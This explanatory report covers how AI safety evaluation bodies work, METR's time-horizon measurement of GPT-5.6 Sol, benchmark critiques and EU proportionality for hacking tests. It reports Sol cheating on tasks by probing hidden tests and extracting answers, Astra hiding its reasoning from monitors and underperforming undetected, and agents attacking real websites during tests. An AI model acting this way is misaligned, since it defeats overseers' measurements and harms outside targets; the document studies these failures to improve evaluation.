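# Designing AI safety evaluation bodies: proportionate testing and the combining of evidence

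## What an evaluation body does and what its designers must decide

An AI safety evaluation body is an organisation that tests AI systems for danger or judges tests that others have run. Some are government institutes, some are non-profits, and some are firms that developers hire. They mostly work on frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models. An evaluation is a planned test or study of what such a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards keep it from doing. Evaluations typically examine whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons, how well it can break into computers, and whether it can act for long stretches without human control.

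Few evaluation bodies are regulators, meaning public authorities that can impose duties on developers and enforce them. Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and Singapore set up AI safety institutes to test models, do research and share information. The European Union's AI Office can also demand information from developers and impose sanctions (*AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, 2024).

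### Why outsiders test

The developer knows its model best because it has the training data, the unreleased versions, the logs of internal use and the staff who built the system. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, from November 2026. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, gave two reasons for not leaving testing to developers alone. First, developers cannot foresee every way their systems might do harm, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Second, developers have a stake in the results, since a company racing its rivals has reason to press its safety staff to narrow a test or approve a model early. Publishing more information would not solve these problems, because some details must stay secret and many need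 an expert to interpret them.

There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues point to British and American government testers who found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. Developers accept part of the case for outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, credited outside assessments in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) with confirming safety claims and adding independence and expertise.

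An outsider with no ties to the developer usually lacks the access that a serious test needs, and one with access depends on the developer to renew it. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

The matter became urgent in 2026, when AI agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, attacked real business and government websites while their developers were testing how well they could hack. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The heads of leading AI companies then promised more outside scrutiny. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that in September executives of six companies signed a White House document that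 included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. In November OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, named four organisations whose staff would assess its work from inside the company, though critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the access was much narrower than promised.

### Where in a model's life tests can take place

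OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows the stages at which testers can examine a model. The earliest is training, when the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, that can be tested long before the model is complete. Evidence that arrives this early can still change how the developer builds the model. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring after the Hugging Face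 attack, in which Astra played no part. It held back some larger training runs for later versions until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

The next stage is internal use, when a developer's own staff use a model before any customer does, often as an agent that writes code on company systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety testing, describes an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model stays within what people have authorised it to do) that could block internal use. It then describes a period of restricted use before Astra became more widely available to staff. A regime that tests only what reaches the public would miss this stage.

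Most outside testing happens in the last weeks before release, when the model is nearly final and time is shortest. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra but got four, and cut the scope of its work to fit. NPR reported that AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A year earlier, the longest any outside tester had with OpenAI's GPT-5 was two to three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Testers then received early checkpoints as well as the versions meant for launch.

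A developer can release a model in steps. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and reserved its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Testing continued afterwards. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which it had configured wrongly, and published results on revised versions of its alignment tests. A week later it added an appendix on a new product, always-on agents that run on Astra. New tools like these can change the risk even when the underlying model stays the same. Britain's AI Security Institute made this point in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) and proposed fresh tests after major updates, new features, and outside discoveries about how to get more out of a model.

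### The kinds of evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. Because the tasks stay the same, evaluators can compare many models across many subjects within days, which no other kind of evidence allows. But the answers to fixed tasks can also end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected contamination and built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new test. The AI Security Institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, since they do not mirror how people use a model.

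In expert red-teaming, a specialist works directly with the model, following a set scenario or pursuing an open goal, to look for dangerous abilities or ways around its safeguards. The specialist can find things that test authors did not think to ask about. SecureBio's biologists questioned Astra's predecessor and judged that it gave experts real help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but still needed a human's judgement and perspective (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). A single score would not have shown both the help it gave and the human input it needed. Red-teaming is expensive, though, and testers usually run each scenario once, so it gives poor estimates of how often something happens.

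An agent task gives the model tools, a computer environment and an objective. In one common form, the model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Such tasks show whether a model can carry out a plan over many steps and recover from its own mistakes. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the AI Security Institute raised the limit on how much text a model could process and produce in one series of simulated attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments). Performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit, so results like this show only the minimum a model can do.

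Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with an AI system than with the means they already had, and only a human trial measures it directly. Researchers give one group the model, give another ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare the results. A model may answer every question correctly and still fail to help a novice who cannot follow the answers. Trials also help evaluators decide what score on a cheaper test should worry them. Trials are slow and need careful design. For safety, participants work on harmless substitutes for the dangerous task, so someone must argue that the substitute is close enough to the real task.

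Evaluators often switch off a model's protections for capability tests, while safeguard tests measure how hard those protections are to get past. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These percentages can overstate a safeguard's strength, because an attacker may try again. If a model resists each attack with probability *p*, and the attacks are independent, it resists all of *n* attacks with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per attack, its chance of resisting 100 attacks is about 37%. OpenAI's harder test for Astra accounts for repeated attempts by counting a success only when the model withstands every allowed attempt. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

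Incident records come from real use and from accidents, including accidents during testing. They show what happened under conditions that no evaluator arranged, so they can expose dangers that nobody had thought to test for. However, they arrive after the event and cover only what someone noticed and wrote down. They can also be contested. California's attorney general cited 80 incidents in a lawsuit against OpenAI, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but no court has yet weighed them. Good records improve later tests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built decoy targets into a simulated version of the evaluation that had gone wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability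 in other settings.

Inspecting company practice means reading documents, interviewing staff and checking logs and security. An audit is an inspection that compares the findings with a stated standard. Testing a model cannot establish whether a thief could copy it, whether the monitoring a company describes is actually running, or whether managers overrule the safety team. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an evaluator draws a conclusion about the whole organisation from one component. What inspectors can establish depends on their access. OpenAI's new assessors may see source code, training data and monitoring systems where their task requires it, but critics complained that none of them can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research (2026), one of the four organisations, had argued in May that without deeper access outsiders might soon be unable to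 verify claims about keeping control of AI.

### Roles and design questions

Public debate tends to confuse several jobs: setting the standard, testing, checking the tester, deciding on release, and enforcing. For Astra, OpenAI set the threshold for "Critical", concluded from its own evaluations that the model had crossed it, judged its own safeguards sufficient, and released the model. SecureBio also tested the model but had no say in the release. SecureBio's own published rules, which build on AEF-1, govern its conduct as a tester. Brundage and colleagues want a stronger check, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States, which could withdraw a tester's accreditation.

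Confusing the jobs does practical harm because a reader who learns that outsiders tested a model may assume they also approved it. But the AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. One body can sometimes sensibly do two jobs, because a regulator that can run tests has less need to take a developer's word. The worst combination, as in Astra's release, is when the party that profits from the decision also writes the standard and applies it.

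Five questions bring out how any evaluation body works.

- Who sets the standard? A company can rewrite its own framework, whereas a law binds every developer but may lag behind the technology.
- Who tests? The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, by one estimate given to NPR, and people with the right skills have often worked alongside those they assess.
- Who pays? Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI evaluators with the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed.
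- Who sees the results? OpenAI supports publication of detailed outside assessments after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else.
- Who can act on them? A developer can delay a release, a regulator can compel or punish, and a customer or insurer can walk away. An evaluator with none of these powers has to persuade someone who has them.

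### How much testing, and what to do when results disagree

Every evaluation has an informational value, which is how much its user learns about the risk in question, and a burden on the developer in money, time, computing power, access and disruption. Designers have to match both to the danger. The AI Security Institute proposed in 2024 to test in stages. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result leads to one or two weeks of tests with more human effort, and a serious one to several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps a human trial. This saves effort on models that pose little danger, but if a light test misses a danger, the deeper tests are never triggered. The institute acknowledged that it did not yet know how far the lighter tests could replace the deeper ones. Testing every model at full depth puts careful developers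 at a disadvantage if only they submit to it. European law has a general principle for weighing such burdens, called proportionality.

The other difficulty is reaching a judgement when the evidence conflicts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also found that Astra was better at controlling the written reasoning that its monitors read, and that it could underperform without detection when testers instructed it to. These abilities affect how far anyone should trust the lower flag count, and averaging the results would hide this. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results, reasoning that the bad ones came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors, but another evaluator could reasonably have been less reassured.

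Some test results seem to conflict only because they measure different things. OpenAI's guidance for outside testers separates claims about the most a model can do, which need the strongest available setup, from comparisons between models, which need identical conditions, and from claims about safeguards, which need a determined attacker. If results still conflict after this check, the evidence must be weighed to reach one stated judgement, which is called evidence synthesis. An evaluation body then needs to decide who does the weighing, what counts for most, and how to tell the reader how much doubt is left.

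## One test with three answers: METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

A single test can produce conflicting results. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, published three estimates of the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR calculated all three from the same data, but they ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. The estimates differed because Sol had cheated on some of the tasks, and evaluators can score a run in which a model cheats in more than one way.

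### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. For example, a reader can't tell from a score of 70% on a set of coding problems how hard those problems are for a person. The paper proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing.

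METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of them with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

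A model also needs a harness, software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR chooses and adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, then launches six independent runs on each task in a separate test set, for a total of about 1,000. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several reviewers check them. Under its standard rule, METR counts cheating as failure.

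METR then fits a curve to the results:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is one half. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of *t*, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from eight to sixteen. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1. To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation on many random resamples of its tasks and runs.

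The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

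### Three ways to score the same runs

METR (2026) tested Sol before its release, with access to the model's written reasoning and to a version that OpenAI called "railfree". METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

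| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures (standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | beyond 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of what Sol can do. The interval after discarding extends from less than two working days to more than five working years.

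The scoring rule alone can change the result. As a simplified example, suppose a task takes people 20 hours and a model attempts it six times. It succeeds twice without cheating, fails twice without cheating, and cheats on the other two attempts. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 67% if cheating counts as success. If other tasks of that length showed the same pattern, the 50% horizon would be below 20 hours under the first rule, at 20 hours under the second, and above 20 hours under the third.

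The right rule depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Marking cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as set, which suits a ranking of models on honest work. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the work honestly, so this is the least cautious rule for a body worried about underestimating a dangerous model. Marking cheating as success measures how often the model passes by any means. That could be useful for studying hacking, but METR did not time people on finding hidden answers. Discarding the cheating runs only works if they resemble the remaining runs, and they will not if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

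The rule also determines how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that at 11.3 hours Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would have been far ahead of both.

### Why a few long tasks matter so much

METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. If a model completes nearly every task, METR has to extend the curve past its longest tasks, and a small change in slope moves the 50% point a long way. Because the scale is logarithmic, the error multiplies the estimate instead of adding a few hours to it.

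METR had few long tasks. After it enlarged its task set in January, the set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Once it discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, it had no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR had already warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Two of Sol's three estimates are above 16 hours, and so is the top of the interval around the lowest one.

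The January revision shows how much the choice of tasks matters even without cheating. METR roughly doubled the number of long tasks, and the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. The revision also raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although none of these models had changed. METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, so its later figures differ somewhat. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could complete most of it.

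METR still inferred that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. This was a reasonable way to handle a broken measurement, but it relied partly on the developer's own numbers. OpenAI had also set the threshold and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR said that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

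### Newer measurements and real work

On 20 November 2026, METR published further results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which examined abilities that could speed up AI research. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, wrote that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task that models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand. Models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations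 useful. Longer tasks help with the ceiling that Sol reached, but METR still has to choose how to score cheating.

A horizon on METR's tasks also does not carry over directly to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both figures had at least doubled since March, but they are far from a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person a work week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimated that agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time at OpenAI, and tasks of about nine minutes at Google. The 16-minute figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. By his calculation, estimates derived from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times too high. Some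 of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may work up to ten times faster.

METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten people, partly because the figures for how long humans take come from a small and biased sample. This seems too strong as a criticism of the method, since a test can track progress on a narrow kind of work without predicting what happens elsewhere, but it is a fair warning against reading the chart as a forecast.

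### Faults in the set-up and in the tasks

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can affect a score. The benchmark uses unfamiliar interactive puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. On the same day in September, Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described Provider Adapter as proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. Under OpenAI's own guidance for outside testers, the 62.7% score is for comparing models and the 99.9% score is for judging the most Astra can do, which the lower score would seriously understate.

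Sometimes the tasks are wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs real faults in open-source software, and automated tests decide whether the repair works. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit covered only the 27.6% of problems that models often failed to solve, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. If every other problem were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Flawed tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, so nobody can tell from the score alone which error is larger.

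### What reviews of safety benchmarks found

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified each by the risks it covers, how it quantifies them, and how its measurements relate to real harm. They found that 170, or 81%, tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Only two tested for unforeseen dangers. In 166 benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Levels of harm were distinguished in 36, and 14 of those had a principled basis for their levels.

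Yu and colleagues also show why a refusal rate is a poor guide to risk. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests in one benchmark and 80.6% of requests about violence and extremism. Self-harm requests made up about 5 in 10,000 real queries, and requests about violence about 79 in 10,000. At these rates, the model would fail to refuse a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a request about violence about once in 650. The failure rate for violence is about nine times that for self-harm, but the estimated exposure is about 140 times as high. Yu and colleagues give a figure for violence more than seven times higher than the one calculated here, which does not follow from their formula. These estimates do not account for how bad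 each failure would be.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and records how each defines its metrics. Of these, 165 test only in English and 137 have stale code repositories. Benchmarks often use the same metric name for different measurements. In one, a "safety score" shows whether a model withholds forbidden information, while in another it is a weighted grade for medical safety. Solanke did not systematically count how often this happens, and his paper is a single-author preprint. Both reviews also weight rarely used and popular benchmarks equally, so they are a better guide to what researchers have built than to what evaluation bodies rely on.

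In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score holds up when the conditions change. They put 401 questions from two benchmarks to GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and through the API, the interface for programmers. They ran each question three times in each setting, with and without web search, for a total of 4,812 responses. Accuracy differed by only two or three percentage points between the website and the API, but web search lowered it by up to eight. On up to 21% of questions, the model gave inconsistent answers across the three identical runs. The study covers only one model family, but a single run through the API, which is common practice, would not have revealed any of these differences.

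### The case for benchmarks

These critics do not want to abandon benchmarks. Yu and colleagues say benchmarks have exposed real vulnerabilities, and Encarnación and colleagues note that they allow standardised, reproducible comparisons. Benchmarks also take less time than a human trial. METR's roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, although repairs and checks for cheating mean the process takes at least one or two weeks.

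Time horizons are most useful for comparing models over time, because an error that affects every model equally does not change the trend. If all of METR's horizons were twice as long as they should be, the doubling time would be the same. METR's January revision gives some support for this. Individual estimates moved by as much as 57%, but the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, though METR reused its old values for the three earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 was less stable, falling from 165 days to 131. An error that grows from one model to the next does change the trend, and Sol's record rate of cheating was an error of that kind.

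### What to record beside a score

An evaluation body can keep these advantages if it publishes enough for others to interpret the score and repeat the test. At a minimum it should record:

- the exact version of the model, and which of its safeguards were active;
- the harness, prompts and tools, any web search, the limits on time and computing, and the number of runs per task;
- the version of the task set, its known faults, how many tasks lie near the level of the score, and whether human times come from people or from estimates;
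- what counts as success, who or what judges it, and how the results combine into one number;
- the rule for cheating, how many runs it affected, and what the score would be under other rules;
- the margin of error, and the range within which the test is reliable;
- the risks that the test does not cover, which only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review spelled out;
- who could review or block the report before publication.

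If the body bases its judgement mainly on other evidence, as METR did with Sol, it should name that evidence and its source, because the score no longer explains the judgement.

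## How much testing to require: the European proportionality test

In the European Union, how much testing an evaluation body should demand is partly a legal question. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. EU law also requires regulators to keep the burdens they impose in proportion to their aims, so demanding too much testing is illegal. But if a regulator demands too little, it may miss a dangerous model.

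Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, proposed a way to apply this principle to AI testing. The paper appeared in *Science* in February 2026 and grew out of workshops run by the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Nine of the 22 authors worked there but wrote in a personal capacity. According to the Commission's notice about the publication, *New paper in Science* (2026), the paper does not represent the AI Office's views or commit the office to anything.

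Under EU law, a measure must meet three conditions. It is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim consistently and with at least a minimum effect. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Judges give regulators some discretion in applying these conditions. In a 1991 case involving the Technical University of Munich, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission needs a power of appraisal when a procedure involves complex technical evaluations. A regulator that can justify its choice of test with evidence therefore has a fair chance of defending it in court.

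### Suitability

Mougan and colleagues measure an evaluation's effectiveness by its informational value. To be informative about a risk, an evaluation must account for how people will use the model and how its output could lead to harm. To be suitable, an evaluation must reach some minimum informational value, and the paper offers four criteria for judging whether it does.

A realistic evaluation reflects real-world conditions, such as incomplete information, messy inputs and human error. A hacking test is less realistic if it gives the model the faulty file than if the model has to find it. A sensitive evaluation can detect meaningful changes in performance. If every model scores near zero or near 100%, the test cannot show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last. A specific evaluation measures something that matters to the risk in question, such as an ability that an attacker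 would need. A test of breaking into software is better evidence about cyberattacks than a general coding test. A rigorous evaluation follows the science of measurement, so that it measures what it claims to and gives consistent results. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol would score poorly on rigour, since the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

Evaluations can meet each criterion to varying degrees. Mougan and colleagues leave the required degree to case-by-case judgement, with advice from scientists, and list the minimum informational value as an open research problem. Until that minimum is settled, a regulator can reject a plainly useless test at this step but will struggle to decide whether a mediocre one is good enough.

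### Necessity and the frontier

At the necessity step, the regulator compares an evaluation with its alternatives. If another evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome, the regulator should require that one instead. The burden consists of intrusiveness and resources. A test is intrusive if, for example, it requires access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupts a service customers use. The resources include the work of designing the test and fitting it into the developer's systems, and the cost of each run.

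Mougan and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each testing method appears as a curve, because evaluators can run it at different strengths, for instance with more tasks or better tools, and each point on the curve is one evaluation. Evaluations below the minimum effectiveness are unsuitable. Of the rest, an evaluation is on the Pareto frontier if no other gives at least as much information for less burden. Only evaluations on the frontier are necessary in the legal sense, and the balancing step consists of choosing among them.

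The graph shows effectiveness on a single axis, but informational value has several dimensions. One test may be more realistic and another more precise. Mougan and colleagues accept that no single metric can capture this. They want researchers to develop a set of metrics that allow for measurement error, and they leave regulators to judge whether any remaining difference between two tests matters for the risk in question. If the difference is negligible, the tests count as equally effective and only the cheaper one is necessary.

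This leaves a lot to judgement, and it makes the necessity step weaker than it looks. The more dimensions a regulator counts, the more likely a burdensome test is to outperform every less burdensome one on at least one of them. The necessity step then rules out few tests and leaves most of the decision to the balancing step. The necessity step is still useful against plain waste, such as a demand for access to a model's internal workings when testing through the ordinary interface would reveal just as much.

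### Balancing

An evaluation fails the balancing step only if its burden is manifestly disproportionate to the information it provides. The regulator should then consider a less burdensome evaluation, even though it will be less informative.

How much testing to require depends largely on the model's risk profile, meaning the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause and the confidence in those estimates. The profile can change during development and after release, and the amount of testing should change with it. When no estimate exists yet, Mougan and colleagues suggest using early indicators such as the training data, the development techniques, the expected number of users and whether the developer will release the model openly.

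The developer's capacity also matters, since a test that a large company could run easily could occupy a start-up for months. Mougan and colleagues would also consider how far the developer created its own constraints. For example, a company that schedules its launch two days after training ends would have a weak case for calling a four-week test disproportionate.

A company's limited capacity is a risky reason to test its model less, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. It is a better reason to give the company help or spare it paperwork. Some American state laws instead use company size as a threshold for whether certain duties apply at all.

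### Three tests of hacking ability

The paper works through one scenario, in which a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three existing tests.

The cheapest test comes from *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024). Mavroudis also co-wrote the *Science* paper. The test uses a version of Nginx, a popular web server, with 14 flaws planted for a competition between automated security tools. For each flaw, the model receives the files that contain it and the type of error it should trigger, then has up to 15 attempts to write an input that triggers that error. Testing one model on all 14 flaws cost between about £1 and $327.

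*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding test that covers both attack and defence on real systems. According to Mougan and colleagues, it more closely matches security experts' working conditions and includes more stages of an attack, so evaluators can see where a model fails. It also takes more effort to set up, because several systems have to run together.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test, with 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. In the main version, the model receives the software and a written description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the unrepaired software but not the repaired version. Wang and colleagues spent more than $40,000 on model access and 1,000 hours of high-end chip time to test eleven models with four sets of agent software.

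| Test | Tasks | Margin of error if a model solves half | Burden | Main use in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | 14 | ±26 percentage points | lowest | screening out weak models |
| BountyBench | 40 | ±15 points | higher, mostly from set-up | showing how far a model gets in an attack |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | ±2.5 points | apparently the highest | measuring ability precisely across varied software |

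The margins in the table come from the standard formula for a 95% margin of error, not from the papers. The formula is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of tasks, and it treats the tasks as a random sample of similar ones. The curves on the frontier flatten because halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Running 300 CyberGym tasks instead of all 1,507 would cut the running cost by about 80%, and the margin would still be only about six points.

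Mougan and colleagues conclude that some versions of each method are necessary. HonestCyberEval can give a modest amount of information more cheaply than the others. CyberGym can reach precision that the others cannot. BountyBench falls between them in cost and reveals more about the stages of an attack. A particular version of a test could still be unnecessary, such as a run of 40 CyberGym tasks that gave a regulator no more information than BountyBench and cost more. Mougan and colleagues base their argument on how the tests are designed, since they do not measure any of the curves.

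A regulator could start by requiring HonestCyberEval. The test gives the model so much help that a clear failure suggests the model would also fail in the real world, where nobody points it to the faulty file. For the same reason, success is only weak evidence of danger. If the model succeeds, or if there are other signs of risk, the regulator could then require BountyBench to learn which parts of an attack the model can manage, or CyberGym to learn how reliably it handles many kinds of software.

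The ladder already has problems at both ends. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved 13 of HonestCyberEval's 14 tasks. Some newer models do worse, such as GPT-4.5, which solved seven, but a test that a 2024 model nearly completed will clear few of today's strongest models. The EU's rules on systemic risk mainly concern those models. Most of them would go straight on to the next test, so the screen would save little.

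CyberGym has also become easier for the best models. When Wang and colleagues published it, the top success rate was about 20%. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Anthropic's report on the model, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic ran all 1,507 tasks and the paper's results come from a subset of 300. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum scores. A frontier test can therefore fail the sensitivity criterion a year later.

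CyberGym is also less realistic than Mougan and colleagues suggest. They describe it as a highly realistic test of finding and exploiting flaws from start to finish, but its main version gives the model a description of the flaw that often reveals roughly where it is, and the model only has to crash the program, not take control of it. A harder setting withholds the description. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a broader test by several of the same researchers, covers finding, demonstrating and repairing flaws, using 920 flaws in 139 projects. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) goes further by simulating networks, and argues that pre-release assessments should include attacks that continue after the first break-in. A regulator that had written the three original tests into a rule would already need to amend it.

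### Tiered testing in numbers

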